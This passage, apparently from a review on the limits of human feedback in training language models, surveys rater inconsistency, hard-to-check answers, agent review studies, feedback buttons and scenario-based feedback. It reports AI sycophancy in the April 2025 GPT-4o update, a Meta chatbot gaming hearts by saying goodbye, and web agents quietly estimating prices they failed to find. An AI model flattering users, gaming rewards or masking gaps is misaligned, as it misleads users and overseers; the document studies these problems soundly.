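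The participants knew what they were deciding and had all the relevant facts, so missing context explains little of this instability. But they gave their usual answer at least four times out of five, so most of their choices were far from random. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by tiredness. An AI can't tell the two apart from a record of choices alone.

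Preferences that people form on the spot can also be worth knowing. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that if someone chooses one answer over another in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on this as a weak preference. Users form impressions on the spot too. If most patients find the plain version of the migraine summary easier to follow, it hardly matters that they had no opinion beforehand. Such preferences are less useful if they depend on something users won't encounter, such as which answer the rater saw first.

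Some preferences do seem settled, especially those about concrete qualities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated answers. Participants who asked for brevity in written comments tended to reward length less in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation. Participants who had asked for longer answers rewarded length more.

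Broader priorities were less informative. People who said that a quality such as factuality was important did not favour answers that scored higher on the researchers' text-based measure of it. They did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong in that quality, so their stated priorities may have been sincere but hard to measure from the text. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of everyone's ratings together. Six conversations are too few to estimate a person's preferences well, so the small gain doesn't show that people have few stable preferences.

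Removing inconsistent raters could also exclude some groups more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on 97 PluriHarms annotators and found that age, income, politics and other characteristics predicted almost none of the differences in consistency. The sample was too small to rule out minor effects or to support firm conclusions about small minorities. But the less consistent half of the annotators were clearly more lenient about harm, so removing them would also remove a point of view. An assistant trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests.

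A developer can instead use repeated items to find bad questions. If many annotators contradict themselves on the same item, the developer can reword it or leave it out without excluding any annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, though they leave open whether acting on the results would produce a better reward model.

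## When users cannot check the answer

A rater can know what an answer is for and what a good one would be, and still be unable to tell whether this one is good. For example, a patient may know why she wants a summary of a migraine trial, but if the summary gives the wrong number of migraine days, she will notice the error only if she can find the figure in the trial report and understand it.

### Breadth and difficulty

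A rater may not know what an answer is for, because a general-purpose system has so many uses. Even when the purpose is obvious, the task may be too difficult for the rater to check the answer. The table sorts four requests by how they would look to a rater with no medical training.

| | The annotator can check the answer | The annotator cannot check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear purpose** | Convert this cake recipe from cups to grams | Can I take this migraine drug with my blood pressure tablets? |
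| **Unclear purpose** | Shorten this email | Summarise this drug trial |

The annotator can compare the shortened email with the original, but doesn't know whether it is going to a manager who wants one line or a colleague who needs the details. The person asking about tablets clearly wants to know if the combination is safe, but only someone like a pharmacist could judge the reply. Even if the developer told the annotator that a physician would read the trial summary, the annotator might not notice that it left out a serious side effect.

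Most people couldn't judge the output of an AI program that reads X-rays, but its users are mostly radiologists, who can. When a radiologist uses a general-purpose assistant, she may ask about a lease, a boiler or her son's chemistry homework, probably because she doesn't know the answer. The more kinds of tasks people use one system for, the more often its answers will fall outside their expertise.

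Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022), in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, made an early attempt to measure where ordinary people could get useful and safe help from such a system. They counted the user's effort as well as the quality of the result. Leaving out the weights that put time and quality on one scale, their cost of using a model for n similar jobs is:

cost = D + n × (W + U + V + L)

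D is the effort of working out how to phrase the request, and W is the effort of adapting it to each job. U is the effort of extracting the answer from the model's output, V is the effort of checking it, and L is the loss, or how far the result falls short of being useful.

Thirty-six volunteers wrote requests for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and rated its answers. Another 34 did the same tasks without it. The tasks were working out discounts, writing to a customer about an investment, suggesting a dish from a list of ingredients and writing a song for a two-year-old. Using GPT-3 took longer than working unaided on every task except the song. Converted back to the original five-point scale, users' ratings of its discount answers averaged about 2.6, while people who worked out the discounts themselves rated their own answers 3.8.

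GPT-3 scored as well as the human volunteers on the recipes. But the volunteers had mostly just named a dish, while GPT-3 often wrote a whole recipe that called for ingredients the cook didn't have.

A member of the research team also scored GPT-3's answers, and these scores differed from the volunteers' scores. The difference doesn't show that the volunteers were fooled, because they were rating usefulness, and a correct answer to a trivial sum may not seem very useful. The study also measured V as the time a volunteer took to give a rating, so someone who glanced at a wrong answer and liked it would have counted as having checked it quickly. Casares and colleagues included safety in their framework, but the volunteers rated only usefulness.

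### What people go by instead

Early experiments suggest that people who can't check an answer may judge it by its length, fluency or apparent confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports that users overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims with the help of retrieved evidence or a model's explanations. Their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong.

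The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), who judged language models' answers over three rounds, tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also merged the separate criteria they had been given into a few overall impressions, and gave different reasons for identical scores. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people read research summaries without knowing who had written them, and some took a logical flow as a sign of credibility, though only six mentioned this.

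*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. But performance was hard to measure. The researchers used an AI judge to score people's work and compared its scores with those of three human raters who didn't know which model each person had used. The correlation was 0.58 for image generation, but only 0.17 for an outreach task and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. Users' ratings would probably not match such an uncertain measure closely, even if users judged performance well.

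A warm tone can also keep users from noticing that a reply agrees with their view of events. Suppose someone complains that a friend cancelled dinner out of spite. A reply can comfort them with or without agreeing that the friend was spiteful. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call such agreement endorsement in *What Users Cannot See*. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more comforting. Replies written as a friend endorsed the poster's view more than the default replies did, while those written as a therapist endorsed it less and more often suggested another way to see things.

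The researchers then showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three replies, and asked them to look for specific behaviours, including three forms of endorsement. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the 90 replies. Both trained raters found a form of endorsement in 30 instances, and most of the lay raters found it in only 18 of those. When endorsement was absent, the lay raters correctly said so 86 percent of the time. They rated the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.73 out of 4 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist.

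With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. Trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge, and their agreement on it was only 0.40, where 0 is chance. The lay raters weren't necessarily wrong about helpfulness. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and they accept that it can be right to side with someone who has been treated unfairly. But a developer who collected only helpfulness ratings would not have learned that the friend was more likely to tell people they were right.

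### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

If lay raters miss things, a developer could ask experts instead. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how well experts agree about mental health advice. They wrote messages from fictional users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. They collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

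Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two safety factors covered how severe any harm might be and how likely it was. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply explained the limits of an AI. The psychiatrists had a written description of each score and had spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences.

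The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. It was 0.27 overall, and ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. By the standard they used, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure to 0.53, which the same standard rates as only "fair".

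Raters disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts (a mean deviation of 0.60 points) than about replies on ADHD (0.46). By Jafari and colleagues' figures, disagreement was just as large on replies to people with hallucinations, although they say it was greatest on suicide and self-harm.

Interviews with the psychiatrists suggested why they differed:

- **Psychiatrist A** first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient about missed opportunities. A's average rating was 4.19.
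- **Psychiatrist B** cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. B's average was 3.76.
- **Psychiatrist C** looked for cultural context and wanted the AI to be explicit about its limits. C's average was 3.64.

The clearest conflict was over boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C scored 332 of the 360 replies at 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 replies that A scored at 4, C scored 163 at 2.

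The psychiatrists also weren't told who the user was. B said that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Describing the user might have brought their ratings closer together, though it probably wouldn't have changed C's mind about disclaimers.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists applied different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their ratings represents none of them. The evidence is strong on boundaries, where psychiatrist C could state the rule and almost always followed it, but weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how often they would have contradicted themselves.

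The paper also describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results section, higher harm scores mean more harm. C gave the highest scores of the three for both severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78. If high scores mean more harm, C was consistently the strictest, as the researchers claim; otherwise, C considered the replies safer than the other two did.

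Psychiatrists whose scores disagree could still give the same preference labels. If A gives two replies 5 and 4, and C gives them 3 and 2, this counts as disagreement in the statistics, but both would choose the first reply. The psychiatrists never chose between replies in the study, so it doesn't show how often their choices would have differed.

### Whether experts should replace lay raters

Experts can notice errors that other people miss, but the two mental health studies suggest that developers still need to tell them what an answer should achieve. Chi and colleagues' trained raters agreed well on how much a reply comforted the user (0.80) and fairly well on whether it offered another way of seeing the situation (0.69). Agreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists on empathy was only 0.20.

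The studies used different replies, numbers of raters and statistics, so nobody should read much into the exact gap. But one likely reason for it is that Chi and colleagues first asked whether a reply did something, whereas Jafari and colleagues asked how well it did it. Experts may be more reliable when they describe an answer than when they give a verdict on it. (A later section covers rubrics that experts write.)

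A developer that wants a verdict has to decide whose to use. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical approach before they start, so that the developer can store it with their ratings instead of averaging out the differences. The developer of a crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in crisis. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't choose weights this way, because the next user could be in crisis or just curious about ways to cope with stress. Replacing lay raters with psychiatrists would therefore leave it with much the same problem.

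Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and Jafari and colleagues use the study only to show that such disagreement can occur. They also point out that patients and carers may have their own standards, so psychiatrists' judgments should not necessarily be final.

Experts don't always check everything, either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some reviews identified problems in a paper's code. One scientist thought the AI reviewer was probably right, but admitted to not having read all the code. In another comment, a scientist reported checking the claim with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A developer who collected that judgement as expert feedback would partly be collecting an AI's opinion.

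### Reviewing an agent's work

Checking is harder still when the user doesn't see how the AI reached its result. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites or editing files, and then reports what it has done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone. Yet *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

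Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review an agent's code when they know exactly what it should do. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks, each with a brief that listed all the requirements. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a defect that the checks did not catch in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

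Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57 percent. Intermediate programmers fixed 39 percent and beginners 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

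People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence ratings were. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. A developer might learn more by asking users how carefully they checked an answer than by asking how sure they are of it. But people use such scales differently, and the thoroughness ratings were informative mainly when Dissanayake and colleagues compared them with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

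Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. Users outside a laboratory rarely get such a report. Someone who approves an agent's spreadsheet may find the mistake in it a month later, or never, and in the meantime the developer has only the approval. Psychiatrist A described a similar delay in mental health, where telling someone they are doing fine "might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years."

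Showing users the agent's steps does not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first of three studies, each with 12 participants, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

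What participants wanted was hard to separate from how difficult the task was. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as the average, highest or weekend price. People also changed their standards as they worked. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough.

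In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan appears to reassure people much as fluent prose does, even if the agent carried it out badly.

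For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before.

### Code review at work

Software companies provide some evidence of what happens when the amount of work to check grows quickly, because programmers have long reviewed each other's code. A programmer or an agent submits changes to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that had set a target of doubling output. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The study concludes that the company kept pace by letting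 more changes skip human review, not by reviewing faster.

When people did review AI-written code, they seem to have put more work into it. AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) also found that human reviewers had 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

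The evidence is unclear on whether programmers generally let AI-written code through more easily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code. All these studies count reviews and comments rather than the mistakes reviewers caught, so an approval after a quick glance counts as a review.

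*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code is already a rubber stamp, because people approve code that looks correct and passes its tests. It proposes that independent agents review the code instead and call in a person when they are uncertain or the risk is high. This is a position paper, and the evidence for AI reviewers is mixed. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, programmers adopted 16.6 percent of the changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 percent of those that people suggested. A survey of programmers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code.

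## What feedback buttons and usage signals record

Users who rate answers to their own requests know what they wanted, but a chatbot's rating buttons don't record it. If the patient with migraines clicks thumbs-up under the summary she requested of the drug trial, the developer receives her request, the answer and one positive mark, which could mean several things.

| What her thumbs-up might mean | What would help the developer find out |
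|---|---|
| The summary is correct | Checking it against the trial report |
| The tone is reassuring | Her reaction to a colder version with the same facts |
| It came quickly | Whether people click less when the service is slow |
| It is better than last time | Her earlier conversations |
| Thanks and goodbye | Whether she sent another message |

A developer can't tell from one click which of these explanations is right, though the rest of the conversation may help. With many clicks, the developer can compare versions of the assistant. If a random half of users get a new version and click thumbs-up more often than the other half, something about the new version probably caused the difference. It could still be any of the things in the table.

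In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft distinguishes explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, from implicit feedback, which a system gathers from their actions, such as sending another message. Microsoft warns that users may not know what the rating options mean, which output they are rating or what the company will do with the rating.

### What ChatGPT's buttons invite

In *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu examined how ChatGPT's feedback features influence what users report. They used Jenny Davis's framework for describing what a design requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows, and for whom. In May 2023 they also surveyed 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, AI forums and the crowdwork site Prolific.

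At that time, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button opened a window with a text box and a few checkboxes. Users who asked for a second answer could also say whether it was better or worse than the first. Of the respondents, 76 percent had used the thumbs buttons, 63 percent had compared a second answer with the first, and 29 percent had written a comment. These figures don't show how common feedback is among all users, because the researchers screened people on Prolific for having given feedback.

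The researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote them. The most common main reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting a technical problem and suggesting new features. Social or ethical concerns came last, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11 percent of the commenters had heard back from the company.

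Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage simple, frequent feedback about performance and discourage users from discussing the system with each other or responding as a group. Users couldn't change a rating after sending it, and people who didn't use ChatGPT couldn't give one. The researchers argue that companies should spend less effort on matching answers to users' preferences and more on discussing with the public what these systems are for. They suggest workshops with people in fields such as education, healthcare and journalism.

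The description of the interface is well supported, since anyone could see what the buttons allowed. It is less certain that the interface made people concentrate on performance, because the survey did not compare it with another interface. Users may simply care most about whether the system works. Commenting on a particular use was the second most common reason for writing, so some users apparently do explain their purpose when they have room to.

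By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced the text box that followed a thumbs-down with a list of categories. Category selections are easier to count than comments, but they give users less room to explain what they needed. Cooper and Zafiroglu found similar feedback features in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

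Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave these hearts to about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained the chatbot to score well on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested versions that gave the hearts different weights.

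Live users gave 9.7 percent more hearts to the version with a small weight on hearts and 28 percent more to the version with a larger weight. The larger increase was from about 1 heart per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The helpfulness score fell by about 4 percent with the small weight and 16 percent with the larger one. That score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so part of the fall could simply reflect differences between what annotators and users like.

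But the second version also clearly said goodbye too often. After the training, 2.8 percent of its answers contained "bye", up from 0.7 percent before. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. From this, the chatbot had learned to say goodbye whether or not the user wanted to leave.

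Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. This is a particular problem for a general-purpose assistant, which may need to ask what an answer is for. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Meta's social chatbots, which play characters that users create. People often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scored long answers higher than questions. If someone types "summarise this trial" and the assistant asks whether they are a patient or a physician, the question may get no thumbs-up even though it leads to a better summary.

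Nie and colleagues also found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings depended on what people were doing, such as romantic role-play or generating images. A model could therefore predict ratings partly from the activity, without assessing the quality of the answer. It could also base its predictions on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation.

Because of these biases, Meta decided not to use predicted thumbs-up as a direct reward for the social chatbots. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, and the predictions only helped select training examples. Nie and colleagues don't say how large each bias was, and the biases might be smaller in an assistant that people use mainly for work.

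### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

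By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks didn't include a test for it. It decided the users' positive reaction outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

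OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. It then tested the model with users, relying on more thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If users tend to reward agreement, both steps would favour a model that agrees too much.

OpenAI is less sure why the model became sycophantic. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believes they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user ratings likely made the shift worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

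OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, which would have tested this explanation. The episode is therefore strong evidence that users can rate a model highly despite a fault its developer considers serious, but weaker evidence that their ratings caused the fault. OpenAI still says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

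In an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. In the later account, it promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its checks before a release;
- block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good;
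- give more weight to the judgement of expert testers;
- let some volunteers try certain updates early and comment on them.

OpenAI also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A user might click thumbs-up on an overly enthusiastic response whether they had shared an idea for a birthday party or said they were thinking of stopping their medication. The enthusiasm does little harm in the first case but could be dangerous in the second.

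### Feedback in users' own words

Users also react to answers in their next message, where they may explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it had left out.

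Feedback was very common by this definition, which is broad enough to include a request for a y-axis label on a chart. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, so they can't show how common it is in general. Every conversation also had at least two messages from the user, which leaves out people who stopped after one answer.

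Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to search for feedback in a larger set of conversations. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, the model found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. Human labellers agreed with each other much better, with an agreement score of 0.70, where 0 is chance.

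Training a model on praise is risky. The researchers found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for helping with things it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised a model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task.

They therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had received a complaint, either with the complaint as input or from the original request alone. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. In the table, the first score in each pair is for training on answers rewritten without the complaint, and higher scores are better.

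| Source of conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations written by researchers. It hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already give clear instructions, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow instructions less closely. Detection errors may also have contributed to the worse results, since some messages were wrongly counted as complaints.

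In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is more useful than these results suggest and that AI judges fail to notice the improvements it produces. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the problem 89 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 percent.

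An AI judge then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because another AI judge decided which problems were fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly (0.24) with human checks on the real conversations.

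The researchers ran the test on answers in which they had planted errors, and agreement with human checks was much higher (0.81). Feedback again helped both models, and the AI judge again often missed the corrected answer, though mainly when the larger model had written it. Telling the models only that something was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of errors they fixed by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. Explaining how to fix the error raised it by 9 and 32 points, respectively.

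While preparing the real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a lot of feedback depends on the user. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. This helps the assistant serve that person, but training it to give everyone vegan recipes would be a mistake. An AI model classified 47.9 percent of the negative feedback as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 percent of its classifications in a sample. So about half of these messages seem to supply context missing from the request, rather than point out a fault that would matter to any user.

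Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training. The researchers compared how likely a model was to write its answer before and after seeing the user's next message, then trained the model towards the version that had seen the message. Training this way on WildChat conversations improved scores on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without making the model worse at other things. So whether training on users' reactions helps seems to depend heavily on the method and on how researchers measure improvement.

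Leaving a conversation is harder to interpret than a complaint. The patient may close the chat because the summary answered her question or because she has given up on it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that scores an assistant's work using the customer's last words and whether they left the session. The system can also score a reaction as unclear, which is probably right for many users who leave without comment. Nie and colleagues counted whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, but a user might do so because they enjoyed the conversation or because they had to repeat their request.

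### The case for feedback from real use

The great advantage of product feedback over annotators' labels is that it comes from people who have a real use for the answer. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. A physician who complains that a summary lacks a confidence interval is reporting a need that a lay annotator might not think of.

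Products also produce far more feedback. If users had reacted to 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages in July 2025, OpenAI would have received about 18 million reactions a week, compared with the roughly 33,000 requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

Recent feedback can be valuable too. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' preferences up to September 2024. It predicted preferences correctly 73 percent of the time on September's data, but only 57 percent of the time on October's. The labels came from annotators, but many of the conversations came from users, so the result suggests that developers need to keep up with what users are doing. Users can also reveal problems that testers miss, and OpenAI was monitoring user feedback when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o.

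Some reactions also predict what users will do later. In Han and colleagues' study, users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The hearts predicted by the reward model also closely matched those that live users gave ten versions of the chatbot. A developer can therefore forecast whether people will like a new version, although the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

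The main objection is that the few people who respond may differ from everyone else. Hearts on Meta's chatbot were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mostly from those uses. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people who used ChatGPT daily were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people with experience of other AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had not used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them. Microsoft also warns that people with moderate views may not respond.

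If satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates, most ratings can contradict what most users think. Suppose 1,000 patients read the migraine summary and 900 are satisfied. If 1 percent of the satisfied patients click thumbs-up and 10 percent of the others click thumbs-down, the developer receives 9 positive ratings and 10 negative ones. With a million patients at the same rates, it would receive 9,000 and 10,000, which would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. To correct for this, the developer would have to find out what the patients who didn't respond thought, for instance by asking a random sample of them or by requesting feedback on selected scenarios.

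## Asking for feedback on a stated scenario

In scenario-specific feedback, the rater judges an answer for a stated user, purpose and setting. For example, a developer might ask which of two summaries of a migraine drug is better for a physician who has a minute to read and is deciding whether to prescribe the drug, rather than just which summary is better. The rater no longer has to guess who made the request, but may still lack a settled preference or be unable to check the answer.

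A developer can collect this kind of feedback in five steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, preferably from records of how people use the system.
2. Write down the user, the purpose and the setting for each one.
3. Show raters the request, the scenario and the answers, and ask which answer would serve that user better.
4. Store the scenario with the preference label.
5. Train on both, or report evaluation results separately for each scenario.

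If the developer doesn't store the scenario, it becomes hidden context.

### One email, two scenarios

Suppose someone asks an assistant to shorten a long email about a furniture delivery. The assistant offers two versions.

> *Short version.* The new chairs will arrive on 14 March, four days late. Hiring replacements until then would cost £200 and needs approval.

> *Detailed version.* The new chairs (order 5512) will arrive on 14 March, four days late. The driver needs the loading bay from 8 am, so someone has to book it with reception. Please count the chairs before signing, because the last order was two short. Hiring replacements until then would cost £200 and need approval.

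In the first scenario, the user is writing to her director, who reads email on his phone between meetings and has to decide about the £200. Most raters would probably choose the short version. In the second, she is about to go on holiday and is writing to the colleague who will receive the delivery. The detailed version is better here, because a colleague with only the short one wouldn't know to book the loading bay.

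Without the scenarios, the developer has two labels that contradict each other. The reward model minimizes its average loss, at 0.69, by giving both versions the same score. If its input includes the scenario along with the request, it can score the short version two points higher than the other version for the director and two points lower for the colleague, which reduces the loss to 0.13 on each label.

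Users can also give feedback on a specific scenario without having to imagine it. Microsoft suggests that an AI product should sometimes ask for feedback itself, for instance when the developer needs it on particular features or scenarios, or from a particular group of users. The product can rotate requests among groups so that nobody gets too many. Microsoft warns that badly timed requests disrupt people's work, and that the choice of when to ask can bias the data. In the email example, the product could ask whether the answer helped and who the email was for.

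### Settling the context first

A reward model that can take a scenario into account still has to get that scenario from somewhere. When a user types "shorten this email", the assistant has to find out or guess who will receive it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, therefore divide the judgement into two steps. The system first infers the context or uses one that someone has specified, then judges the answers within that context.

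They show that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from the two steps. Let T be the true difference in value between two answers and E the reward model's estimate of it. If c is the user's real context and g is the context the system guessed, then:

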